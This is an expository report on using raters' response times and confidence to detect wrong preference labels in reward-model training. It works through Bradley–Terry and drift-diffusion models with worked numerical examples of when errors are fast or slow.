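# Fast errors, slow errors and confidence: can response time flag wrong preference labels?

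## Response time, confidence and what counts as a wrong label

Companies train their AI assistants partly on preference labels. A person, the rater, reads two model outputs for the same prompt and records which one is better. The pair of outputs is a comparison, and the recorded choice is the preference label. Some labels are wrong, and checking them all by hand would cost too much. Psychologists have long studied the speed of a choice and the chooser's confidence in it, and either could in principle show which labels to check.

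Suppose a rater chooses after 8 seconds in one comparison and after 90 seconds in another. The times alone don't show which label deserves less trust. Eight seconds may be too short for reading, or one output may be so poor that a glance is enough. Ninety seconds may reflect a close call or just a long text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how raters read 1,000 comparisons, which averaged 356 words each, including the prompt. At four words a second, reading that many words takes 89 seconds, so a 90-second choice could involve almost no hesitation. Eight seconds is enough to read only about 32 words, but raters do not need to read every word. Those in the study skipped more of the output they rejected than of the one they chose, mostly towards the end, which suggests that people often spot the weaker answer early.

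### How a choice trains a reward model

De Langis and colleagues collected preference labels in a typical way. They recruited 300 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, gave them instructions and practice items, and asked each to pick the more helpful output in ten comparisons. Three people judged each comparison.

Developers then usually train a reward model, which assigns each output a numerical score, and adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a choice is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

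P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / s))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs and s is a noise scale, which most applications set to 1. With s = 1, a reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) start by assuming that each output has a fixed reward, that a random disturbance shifts each reward at the moment of judgement, and that the rater picks the output with the higher total. If the disturbances have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the logistic formula follows exactly.

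The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The loss for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. If the model already scores A higher than B by 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label favouring A and 2.13 for a label favouring B. The label for B also pushes the scores about seven times as hard, because the push is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice (0.88 against 0.12). A wrong label on an easy comparison therefore affects the reward model more than a right one.

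The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for mistakes. When two outputs' scores differ by 2, it predicts that raters will choose the lower-scoring one 12% of the time. That 12% includes cases where raters misread, changed their minds or liked that output better.

### Three standards for a wrong label

A label is wrong only against some standard, and three standards are in common use.

One standard for calling a label wrong is a checkable fact. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a polished output names Sydney while a clumsy one names Canberra. A rater who picks the polished output has missed a factual error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that raters may reward a confident answer that is false. Reflection alone will not fix such a label if the rater believes the false answer.

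By another standard, a label is wrong if it conflicts with the rater's own considered view. For example, a tired rater might pick the longer of two summaries but would pick the shorter after reading both again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such instability in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI outputs. One rater had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another had given scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think that the second rater built a judgement on the spot, since the answer can look balanced or evasive depending on what comes to mind. They classify the greeting as a case of no opinion at all, which is a problem for the standard, because if the rater has no considered view, none of the three scores can conflict with it. These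 examples come from 44 repeated judgements that the researchers had selected for a difference of at least 15 points, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The remaining standard is the view of other raters. A rater who prefers a two-line answer when most people want a full explanation disagrees with the majority, even if she has missed no fact and would choose the same way tomorrow. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats each label as a random draw from the preferences of a population. On that view, if 30% of people prefer the short answer, 30% of the labels should favour it, and deleting them would distort the reward model. Minority tastes are also hard to tell from carelessness when overall agreement is low. The raters in de Langis and colleagues' study had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

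A signal can detect one kind of wrong label and miss another. Repeating a comparison catches the tired rater's choice but misses the Sydney label, because a rater with a false belief will probably choose the same answer again. It also misses the difference between a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and other raters who take it to mean "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks cannot find this kind of difference.

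Confidence can also mislead when the majority is wrong. In studies summarised in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, psychologists asked people two-choice questions, deliberately including many whose popular answer is false. Confidence rose with the popularity of the chosen answer, so confident answers were more likely to be correct where the majority was right but less likely where it was wrong. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports this pattern in about 20 tasks. If preference labels behave the same way, flagging low-confidence labels would find minority tastes fairly well, but where many raters wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, it would flag those who correctly chose Canberra.

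Confidence ratings can also miss unstable choices. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021) found that moment-to-moment changes in how precisely people represent the value of the options affected how consistent their choices were, but not the confidence they reported. So a rater may feel sure of a choice that she would later reverse.

### Being sure and preferring strongly

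Response time is the time from when a comparison appears to when the rater chooses, including reading time. Stated confidence is the rater's report of how likely her choice is to be correct, or how sure she feels that the chosen output is better. Stated preference strength is her report of how much better the chosen output is. In the public preference datasets HelpSteer3 and MultiPref, HelpSteer3 raters grade their preference from 1 to 3 in favour of either output, and MultiPref raters mark it as slight or clear. Without such a grade, a label records only which output the rater preferred. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) are interested in response time because faster choices often go with stronger preferences, so time might substitute for the missing grade.

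A rater's confidence that A is better is different from how much better she thinks A is. If two recipes are identical except for one misspelt word, she can be certain which is better and still find the difference trivial. If two answers to a tax question recommend opposite steps, she may believe that one is far better but be unsure which. In the Bradley–Terry formula, preference strength corresponds to the reward gap, while the reliability of the choice depends on the gap divided by the noise scale. A gap of 0.5 with a noise scale of 0.1 gives a 99% chance of choosing A, while a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2 gives 73%. Khorasani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot separate the gap from the noise scale, because multiplying both by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

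Lee and Coricelli (2020), in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, measured the strength of a preference (the difference in value between two options) separately from certainty about those values. They analysed data from 44 people who rated snack foods, reported how certain they were of each rating, and then made 100 choices between pairs of snacks. After each choice, participants used a slider to show how confident they were in it. Confidence rose with strength and, separately, with certainty (standardised coefficients of 0.28 and 0.07). Response time fell as strength grew (−0.21) but showed no clear relation to certainty (−0.01).

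The evidence is less settled on whether people make more stable choices when they are certain about their values. *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know* reports that people's choices were more consistent with their earlier ratings when they were confident about both items. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* reports that certainty raised confidence in the choice but had no significant effect on consistency. That experiment offered three options at a time, which may account for some of the difference.

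Raters tend to agree more often when strength grades are higher. Khorasani and colleagues hid one rater's judgement at a time in HelpSteer3 and kept the cases in which all the other raters of that comparison favoured the same output. The hidden rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time when the others' average grade was low and 100% of the time when it was in the middle or high range. These rates are high partly because the test leaves out every comparison on which the other raters were split. The researchers do not claim that the grades measure confidence, or that a high grade reflects a large reward gap rather than low noise.

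### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. Discrimination is how well a signal separates wrong answers from right ones. In the table, three imaginary raters each judge 100 comparisons with checkable answers and get 60 right. Rater 1 is based on an example in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014).

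| | Confidence on the 60 right answers | Confidence on the 40 wrong answers | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% on all | 80% on all | 86% | 1.00 |
| Rater 2 | 60% on all | 60% on all | 60% | 0.50 |
| Rater 3 | 70% on 35, 50% on 25 | 70% on 15, 50% on 25 | 60% | 0.60 |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly drawn right answer above a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Rater 1 overstates her accuracy by 26 percentage points, yet reviewing every answer below 85% confidence would catch all 40 errors and no right answers. Rater 2 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold helps find the errors. Rater 3 is also calibrated, and reviewing the answers given at 50% confidence would mean checking half of the comparisons to find 25 of the 40 errors. Flagging wrong labels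 therefore requires discrimination, while calibration matters once a developer uses the percentages themselves, for instance to weight each label by its stated chance of being right.

Response time is measured in seconds, so we can't assess its calibration until we convert it into a probability, but it can still help distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. The AUC can understate how well it does this. If very fast and very slow answers are both often wrong, ranking answers from fast to slow may give an AUC close to 0.5, even though a rule with two cut-offs would find many errors.

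### Comparisons, raters and single answers

"Slow answers are more often wrong" can mean at least three things. It may mean that comparisons between outputs of nearly equal quality take everyone longer and get more wrong labels. It may mean that raters who work slowly are less accurate than those who work fast. Or it may mean that when a rater judges the same comparison more than once, her slow answers are wrong more often than her quick ones.

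These claims can lead to opposite conclusions about slow answers. A hurried rater might give 50 answers at about 10 seconds, 70% of them right, and 50 at about 30 seconds, 50% right. A careful rater might give 50 at about 40 seconds, 90% right, and 50 at about 80 seconds, 70% right. Each rater's slower answers are less accurate. In the pooled labels, however, answers that took more than 35 seconds are 80% right, while faster ones are 60% right. Flagging the slowest half of the pool would select all of the careful rater's answers and none of the hurried rater's.

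Published results often don't show whether differences in response time come from the comparisons or the raters. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 against 315 milliseconds per word. Difficult comparisons could produce that gap, and so could slow raters who disagree with everyone. Kaufmann and colleagues account for differences between raters by ranking each rater's response times separately. The rankings still reflect differences between comparisons, which suits their aim of learning which preferences are strong.

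The remedy also depends on the level. A hard comparison needs more raters, while an unreliable rater needs to be checked. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater as labeling either with full commitment or at random. Only a finding about single answers would justify distrusting one label because its rater was unusually slow on that comparison.

Labelling records seldom allow a test at this level because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Laboratory psychologists get closer by showing one person many stimuli of equal difficulty. Fleming and Lau attribute the remaining changes in accuracy and confidence to noise inside the observer. Accumulation models, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and triggers a choice, make their most precise predictions about errors under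 these conditions.

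## What accumulation models predict about the speed of errors

The most widely used accumulation model is the diffusion model, also called the drift-diffusion model. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald solved the underlying problem of how long someone who pays for each observation should keep collecting data before deciding. Psychologists began using the model in the 1960s to study perception and memory. In its simplest form, it predicts that a rater's errors take exactly as long as her correct choices. Errors are faster or slower than correct choices only when something in the model varies, and whether response time could help to flag a wrong label depends on what varies.

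### The basic model

Suppose that output A is better than output B. A rater comparing them starts with an evidence total of 0. In each short time dt, the total changes by v × dt plus a random amount with mean 0 and variance dt. The drift v is larger when the comparison is easier. The rater chooses A if the total reaches the boundary at +a and B if it reaches the one at −a. A more cautious rater has a larger a. The random part's variance of 1 per unit of time ("unit noise") fixes the scale for v and a. The unit of time is arbitrary.

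Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this version of the model for preference labels, with the drift equal to the difference in reward between the outputs. Two formulas describe its behaviour:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When v is 0, the mean time is a².

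| Boundary a | Drift v | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 1.93 |

These values are realistic. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) reports that the product of drift and boundary is usually around 1 in fits to two-choice experiments when noise is scaled this way.

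The first three rows of the table show that raters choose faster and more accurately when a comparison is easier. The second and fourth rows show that a more cautious rater is slower and more accurate. Faster choices are therefore more accurate when the difference in speed comes from the difficulty of the comparison, but less accurate when it comes from the rater's caution. Neither pattern describes the speed of the errors a rater makes on a single comparison at a fixed level of caution.

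The formula for P(correct) is the Bradley–Terry formula with a noise scale of 1/(2a), so a cautious rater behaves like one with less noise. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out that assuming the same boundary for all raters means assuming the same noise scale for all of them.

In the model, an error is a choice against the drift, whether or not the choice is factually wrong. If a rater believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, her drift is towards the answer that names Sydney, so choosing Canberra counts as an error in the model.

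Measured response time also includes time spent outside the decision, such as taking in the stimulus and pressing a key. Sawarni and colleagues note that this extra time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. This seriously complicates the analysis of outputs hundreds of words long. The model was also built for much quicker choices, and *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) recommends it only for single-stage decisions with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions* (Ratcliff and Rouder) suggests that at much longer times people probably make several attempts at a decision, perhaps with different information each time. For preference labels, the model's predictions are therefore hypotheses to test on labelling records.

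### Why errors take as long as correct choices

If somebody else decides when a rater must answer, a longer time lets her gather more evidence and makes her more likely to be right. With a drift of 1, she is right 69% of the time after 0.25 units of time, 84% after 1 unit, and 98% after 4 units. This relationship need not hold when she decides for herself when to stop.

A rater who stops when the evidence reaches a boundary will stop early if the evidence happens to be clear and continue if it happens to be mixed. *Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (Strzalecki, 2023) calls this the selection effect. In the basic model, it exactly cancels the benefit of extra time.

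The cancellation follows from a mirror argument. Take any path that the evidence total could follow from 0 to +a, arriving at time t. Its mirror image goes from 0 to −a and also arrives at time t. Without drift, the two paths would be equally probable. A drift of v multiplies the probability of a path that ends at x after time t by exp(vx − v²t/2). The path to +a therefore gains a factor of exp(va − v²t/2), and its mirror image a factor of exp(−va − v²t/2). Dividing one by the other removes the term with t:

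odds of a correct choice at time t = exp(2av)

With a = 1 and v = 1, the odds of a correct choice are 7.4 to 1 (88%) at every response time. If a rater with a fixed drift and boundary could judge the same comparison a thousand times from scratch, her hundred fastest and hundred slowest choices would be equally accurate on average. Choice and response time are conditionally independent given v and a, so response time would have an AUC of 0.5 for finding errors among these choices.

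Ratcliff and McKoon report that experiments almost always contradict the prediction that errors take as long as correct responses. Something must therefore vary from one decision to the next, or the boundary must change while the rater is deciding.

### Varying drift makes errors slow

Suppose half of the comparisons are easy, with a drift of 2, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.5. The boundary is 1 for both.

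| | Correct | Wrong | Mean time, correct or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (v = 2) | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| Hard (v = 0.5) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.92 |

Within each row, errors and correct choices take the same time. To get the average over both rows, each time must be weighted by how often it occurs:

errors: (0.018 × 0.48 + 0.269 × 0.92) / (0.018 + 0.269) = 0.90

correct choices: (0.982 × 0.48 + 0.731 × 0.92) / (0.982 + 0.731) = 0.67

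Errors are slower because 94% of them come from hard comparisons, compared with 43% of correct choices. Ratcliff and Rouder explain slow errors in the same way, by averaging over two processes, one that takes 400 milliseconds and is right 95% of the time and another that takes 600 milliseconds and is right 80% of the time. Errors then average 560 milliseconds and correct choices average 491 milliseconds.

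In this example, a slow answer is a sign of a hard comparison. Accuracy is 92% among the fastest answers and falls towards 73%, the accuracy on hard comparisons, among the slowest. If a developer already knows that a comparison is hard, for instance because several raters disagreed about it, response time doesn't help identify which of its labels are wrong.

Drift can also vary when the stimulus stays the same. Ratcliff and Rouder give the example of a person who remembers the same word better, or pays more attention to it, on one occasion than on another. If a rater's attention varies in this way, her slow answers to a given comparison are more likely to be errors than her fast ones, and response time would be evidence about whether an individual label is wrong. We can't tell from the averages alone which kind of variation produced them.

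### A varying starting point makes errors fast

In this case, the drift and the boundary are still 1, but the evidence total starts at +0.5 half of the time and at −0.5 the other half. A total that starts at −0.5 is already halfway to the wrong choice.

The mirror argument no longer holds for each start, because the two boundaries are at different distances. Srivastava and colleagues give the mean time for choices that end at each boundary. With unit noise and a starting point x, the formula for correct choices is:

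mean time if correct = (2a / v) × coth(2av) − ((a + x) / v) × coth(v(a + x))

Here coth is 1/tanh. The formula for errors is the same with −x in place of x. At x = 0, both reduce to (a/v) × tanh(av), as they should. The probability of an error is:

P(error) = (exp(−2vx) − exp(−2av)) / (exp(2av) − exp(−2av))

| Starting point | Wrong | Mean time if wrong | Mean time if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 3.2% | 0.99 | 0.42 |
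| −0.5 | 35.6% | 0.42 | 0.99 |

The frequency-weighted average time is 0.46 for errors and 0.65 for correct choices. About 92% of the errors come from the bad start, where the total begins close to the wrong boundary. Accuracy now rises with the time taken, from 73% among the fastest answers to 88% among the slowest.

In 1968, the psychologist Donald Laming offered an explanation for why the starting point varies. According to Ratcliff and McKoon, he proposed that people begin to sample before the stimulus appears, when they collect only noise, which moves the total up or down at random. With unit noise, sampling for a quarter of a time unit before the stimulus gives the starting points a standard deviation of 0.5, about as much as in the example.

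A fixed habit can have the same effect as random variation. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat*, simulated a decision maker whose total always starts nearer to the boundary for one side of the screen. Suppose a rater's total starts 0.5 towards the output on the left, and the better output is on the left half of the time. Her total then starts 0.5 nearer to the correct boundary in half of the comparisons and 0.5 further from it in the other half. Her decision time averages 0.46 for errors and 0.65 for correct choices, exactly as before.

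In this case, however, a developer who knows which side the rater chose learns nothing more from her response time about whether she was correct. The formula for mean time gives the same value for a drift of v and a drift of −v, so her left-hand choices average 0.42 and her right-hand choices 0.99, whether they are correct or wrong. The left-hand choices are 73% correct and the right-hand choices 95%, so the useful check is on the side she chose. Nguyen and Reinagel also found that errors are slow when the side bias is in the drift rather than in the starting point.

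### Moving the boundary reverses the pattern

Ratcliff and McKoon combine both kinds of variation in one model. If the drift is 2 or 0.5 and the starting point is +0.5 or −0.5, with all four combinations equally frequent, changing only the boundary shows the effect of caution.

| Boundary a | Overall accuracy | Mean time, errors | Mean time, correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 71% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
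| 1 | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 93% | 2.66 | 1.90 |

Errors are faster than correct choices when the boundary is 0.75 and slower when it is 2. A rater's boundary is nearer under speed emphasis than under accuracy emphasis, so the same person judging the same comparisons could make fast errors when hurrying and slow errors when being careful. Experiments described later in the report show this reversal.

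With a boundary at 0.75, a shift of 0.5 in the starting point covers two thirds of the distance, so a shift toward the wrong boundary often determines the choice. The same shift covers only a quarter of the distance to a boundary at 2. The drift then has time to overcome it on easy comparisons, and nearly all errors come from hard ones.

In the middle row, where the boundary is 1, errors and correct choices take almost the same time on average, as in the basic model. But accuracy still depends on response time. It is 78% among the very fastest answers, about 85% around time 0.6, and 76% at time 2, and it tends towards 73% for still slower ones. Comparing average times would miss this pattern because the fast errors and slow errors offset each other. A flag would need two cut-offs here, one for fast answers and one for slow ones.

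Ratcliff and Rouder note that, with both kinds of variation, errors can be fast where accuracy is very high and slow where it is intermediate, even within one level of emphasis on speed or accuracy. When a comparison is very easy, little besides a starting point close to the wrong answer can produce a wrong choice. A rule such as "distrust slow answers" could therefore work on close comparisons and fail on obvious ones.

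### Other sources of fast errors

Some answers may involve no accumulation at all. A rater who wants to finish quickly might click before reading, and she would be right half the time. Suppose she does this in 10% of comparisons, taking 0.1 units of time, and otherwise follows the basic model with a = 1 and v = 1. Errors then take 0.55 units on average and correct choices take 0.72, and guesses account for about a third of all errors. A flag for very fast responses would easily catch most of these guesses, since no real decision ends so early, but half of the labels it removed would be correct.

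Ratcliff and McKoon allow for a broader class of stray answers, such as those given during a lapse of attention. They first remove responses with extremely short or long times, usually no more than 2% to 3% of the total, and then assume that a small share of the rest are strays. They also assume that the strays' times are spread evenly over the whole range, which would make these answers hard to find by their speed.

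Evidence may also arrive in jumps. The total moves continuously in the diffusion model, but a Lévy flight model lets it make occasional large jumps. *Explaining Fast Errors in Perceptual Decision Making* (Voss, 2023) compares this model with a variable starting point as rival explanations of fast errors. Drift has had little time to act before an early jump, so a jump that crosses a boundary then is nearly as likely to reach the wrong one as the right one. Later choices reflect more of the drift and are more accurate. In preference labelling, a jump might correspond to a rater noticing one striking sentence and deciding at once.

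In the basic model, false beliefs are enough to produce fast factual errors. Suppose a rater's drift is 0.5 towards the correct answer in 90% of comparisons. In the other 10% she holds a firm false belief, and her drift is 2 towards the wrong answer. With a boundary of 1, her factual errors take 0.80 time units on average and her correct answers take 0.92. Strzalecki notes that slow answers are more often correct than fast ones on problems that psychologists design to make the first instinct wrong. Preference labels could show the same pattern when a prompt has a plausible but false answer.

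### Boundaries that fall with time

All the models so far keep the boundary constant until the rater decides, but she might settle for less evidence as time passes. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) proved in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that if the drift is fixed, the starting point is 0 and the two boundaries are symmetric, accuracy falls with response time if and only if the boundary falls over time, and rises if and only if the boundary rises.

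The proof uses the mirror argument again. If the drift is v and the boundary at time t is a(t), the odds that a choice made at time t is correct are exp(2v × a(t)). With a drift of 1 and a boundary that falls from 1 to 0.5, accuracy drops from 88% to 73%. A falling boundary therefore makes slow answers less reliable, even when one rater judges one comparison at a constant drift.

A second theorem deals with a mixture of comparisons. Suppose that drifts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, where the sign shows which output is better. With unit noise, the probability that a choice at time t is correct is:

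P(correct at time t) = Φ( a(t) / √(1/s² + t) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s = 1 and the boundary stays at 1, accuracy is 84% for immediate answers, 76% at time 1 and 69% at time 3. The boundary would have to double by time 3 to keep accuracy constant. Slow answers in a mixed pool are therefore less accurate unless raters require much more evidence the longer they take.

Fudenberg and colleagues also asked when a decision maker should lower the boundary. In Wald's problem, she knows how large the difference between the options is and only needs to find out which is better. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, she concludes that it was noisy and has no reason to lower the boundary. Fudenberg and colleagues consider a decision maker who does not know the size of the difference and loses a constant amount of utility for each moment of thought. If the evidence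 is still balanced after a long time, she concludes that the options are probably about equally good, so she would lose little by choosing the wrong one. Her best boundary therefore shrinks to zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t.

The boundary doesn't have to fall at every moment, so accuracy on one comparison can rise for a while. Averaged over comparisons, however, accuracy never rises with time if the differences the rater expects match the ones she meets. This result covers one person within one class of decisions, and it may not hold in a pool that mixes hurried and careful raters. The theory also doesn't require a falling boundary in general, because Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any boundary is optimal for some cost of time that varies as the decision goes on.

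Fudenberg and colleagues tested the model on an earlier experiment in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then each made 100 choices between pairs of them. A choice counted as correct if it went to the food with the higher rating. When they fitted a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht) to each person, the slope h differed significantly from zero for 36 of the 39. Comparing the times of errors and correct choices directly gave a less clear result. The difference was significant for only 12 people, all of whom were quicker when correct. Seven people were slower on average when correct, but not significantly so. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few errors to detect a difference in more people.

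The fits also depend on treating the difference in ratings as the drift. If a person's drift for the same pair of foods varied from one choice to the next, that variation could be mistaken for a falling boundary. If the boundary is constant at a and the drift varies normally around v with standard deviation η, the odds of a correct choice at time t are exp(2av / (1 + η²t)). A fixed drift v gives the same odds with a boundary of a / (1 + η²t), which is the form that Fudenberg and colleagues fitted.

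### Data that could separate the explanations

The accuracy of the fastest answers can distinguish some causes of fast errors. Guesses made before any evidence arrives are 50% correct, however easy the comparison is. If the starting point varies, the fastest answers are better than chance and improve as comparisons get easier. Jumps also push accuracy towards 50% among the earliest decisions, but unlike guesses, they can happen only after the rater has taken in part of the comparison. If a side bias is the cause, the link between time and accuracy disappears once the answers are grouped by the side chosen.

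Accuracy at each response time isn't enough to identify the cause of slow errors, since a falling boundary and a varying drift can produce identical curves. The response times themselves can help, because a falling boundary eventually forces a decision and leaves far fewer very slow answers, especially on hard comparisons. Fudenberg and colleagues note that the basic model predicts times that are too long for these comparisons, which favours a falling boundary over a constant one. Nguyen and Reinagel point out that researchers still disagree about whether people should lower their boundaries at all.

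Nguyen and Reinagel varied the settings of a model that allows both the starting point and the drift to vary. Correct choices were slower than errors only if the starting point varied, and faster only if the drift varied. When both varied, many combinations gave the same gap between error times and correct times. They conclude that fitting such a model to data cannot reliably recover the true amount of each kind of variation. Stine et al. (2020) raise the more basic doubt that people and animals in such experiments may not be adding up evidence over time at all, even when the task encourages them to.

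These tests need many errors, because researchers have to estimate accuracy separately for each range of response times. In the *Online Appendix to Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (2018), Fudenberg and colleagues observe that researchers have to group real data into such bins before they can compute any useful statistic. A rater who is right 88% of the time makes 12 errors in 100 comparisons, an average of about two per bin if there are five bins.

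Repeated judgements of one comparison by the same rater would be the most informative data for preference labels, because slow answers should still be worse than fast ones if her attention wanders or her boundary falls. But she reads the outputs faster the second time, and may repeat her first choice if she remembers it. Different comparisons of equal difficulty avoid these problems but require a measure of difficulty that does not come from response times.

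## How accumulation models derive confidence from evidence and time

A rater's stated confidence can add to what her response time shows only if it depends on something other than time. The basic diffusion model seems to offer nothing else. She chooses when her evidence total reaches a boundary, so she has the same amount of evidence for her choice every time. *Metacognition in human decision-making* points out that if confidence reflected the evidence at the moment of choice, she would be equally confident in all her choices. Confidence can't simply reflect the drift either, because a rater who could observe the drift directly would know at once which output was better and wouldn't need to accumulate evidence.

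People usually report lower confidence after slow decisions. Theorists have explained this by assuming that the decision maker takes elapsed time into account, keeps a separate total of evidence for each option, or continues to collect evidence after choosing. These models make different predictions about whether confident errors are fast or slow.

### Not knowing how hard the comparison is

A rater who doesn't know the drift can learn something about it from how long she has taken. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues, 2024) compares collecting 10 units of evidence in one second with collecting the same amount in two. Evidence that builds up faster probably comes from an easier decision, so the person can be more confident in the answer.

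Fudenberg and colleagues' formula for accuracy in a mixed pool of comparisons, where drifts vary normally around 0 with standard deviation s, puts numbers on this. For a constant boundary a, it reads:

P(correct) = Φ( a / √(t + 1/s²) )

A rater who knows the mixture can use this probability as her confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Once her total reaches a at time t, her beliefs about the drift are normal with mean a / (t + 1/s²) and variance 1 / (t + 1/s²). The formula gives the probability that the drift is positive. The table shows her confidence for a boundary of 1, along with two cases in which she knows more about the drift.

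| Decision time | Knows only the spread of drifts (s = 1) | Knows that the drift's size is exactly 1 | Knows that its size averages 1, with standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 88% | 87% |
| 1 | 76% | 88% | 83% |
| 4 | 67% | 88% | 73% |

Time has no effect in the middle column, as in the basic model, because only the drift's direction is in doubt. In the last column, all comparisons are equally difficult but her attention varies. Calder-Travis and colleagues focus on this case and show that an ideal observer would rank her choices by X / (1 − γ + γt), where X is the evidence for the chosen option and γ lies between 0 and 1. The last column corresponds to γ = 0.2. When the observer believes that the drift never varies, γ is 0 and time has no effect.

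A falling boundary strengthens the effect. If the boundary has dropped from 1 to 0.5 by time 1, confidence at that point is 64% instead of 76%.

In all these versions, a rater is most confident in her fastest choices, both right and wrong. Schustek and Moreno-Bote (2014), in *A theory of decision-making using diffusion-to-bound models*, argue that this kind of model can reproduce all the known effects of confidence, including higher average confidence in correct choices than in errors. It can produce that difference in a mixed pool, because errors there are slower. But it must assign the same confidence to two choices that a rater makes at the same boundary after the same time, even if one is right and the other wrong. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen, in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, observe that people's confidence also depends on the strength of the stimulus, which a single total with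 constant boundaries can't explain.

If this account were complete, a developer who knew a rater's decision times would learn nothing more from her confidence. Confidence could still help when labels from several raters are pooled, because raters may set different boundaries. A hurried rater with a boundary of 1 who decides after 0.25 time units has a confidence of 81%. A careful rater with a boundary of 2 who decides after 4 units, sixteen times as long, has the same confidence and is just as likely to be right. Confidence could also help because the recorded response time includes reading, while a rater may have some sense of how long she hesitated.

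However, treating speed as a sign of ease can mislead a rater. When only the starting point varied in the earlier example, the fastest answers were 73% correct and the slowest 88%. A rater unaware of this variation would be most confident in her least accurate answers, and her confidence would have an AUC below 0.5.

### The balance of evidence

In 1972, the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed that people keep a separate total of the evidence for each of two options and choose the one whose total reaches its boundary first. In this model, confidence is the winning total's lead at that moment, which Vickers called the balance of evidence. Since the winning total is always at its boundary, confidence varies only with the losing total, and is higher when that total is lower.

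Suppose each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of favouring the better output, and a rater chooses an output as soon as three pieces favour it.

| Final score | Pieces of evidence seen | Chance that the choice is correct | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 3 | 77% | 20% |
| 3–1 | 4 | 69% | 36% |
| 3–2 | 5 | 60% | 44% |

The rater, the comparison and her level of caution are the same in all three rows, yet the size of her lead helps to separate right choices from wrong ones. If she instead waited until one output was three pieces of evidence ahead, as in a diffusion model, she would choose correctly 77% of the time, no matter how many pieces she had seen.

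In this race, the most confident errors are the fastest, because the better output has had little time to collect points. Each final score also corresponds to a different number of pieces of evidence, so if pieces arrive at a steady rate, response time is as informative as confidence. Evidence in a text arrives less regularly. One rater might find three flaws in the first paragraph of an answer and then spend half a minute checking the rest, while another might go back and forth to a score of 3–2 in the same time. Only their confidence would then show which label was less likely to be correct. Even so, a fifth of the errors in this example occur at 3–0, where nothing distinguishes them from correct labels with the same score.

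Vickers's hypothesis, in which time itself plays no part in confidence, also explains why confidence sometimes rises with time. Fetsch and colleagues describe how the pattern depends on who ends the decision. If an experimenter stops the rater after a set number of pieces of evidence, she will be more confident after a longer look, because the better output leads by 2 on average after 10 pieces and by 10 after 50. If she decides when to stop, her long decisions are the ones in which the evidence for the losing output stayed close to the evidence for the winner, so she is less confident in them.

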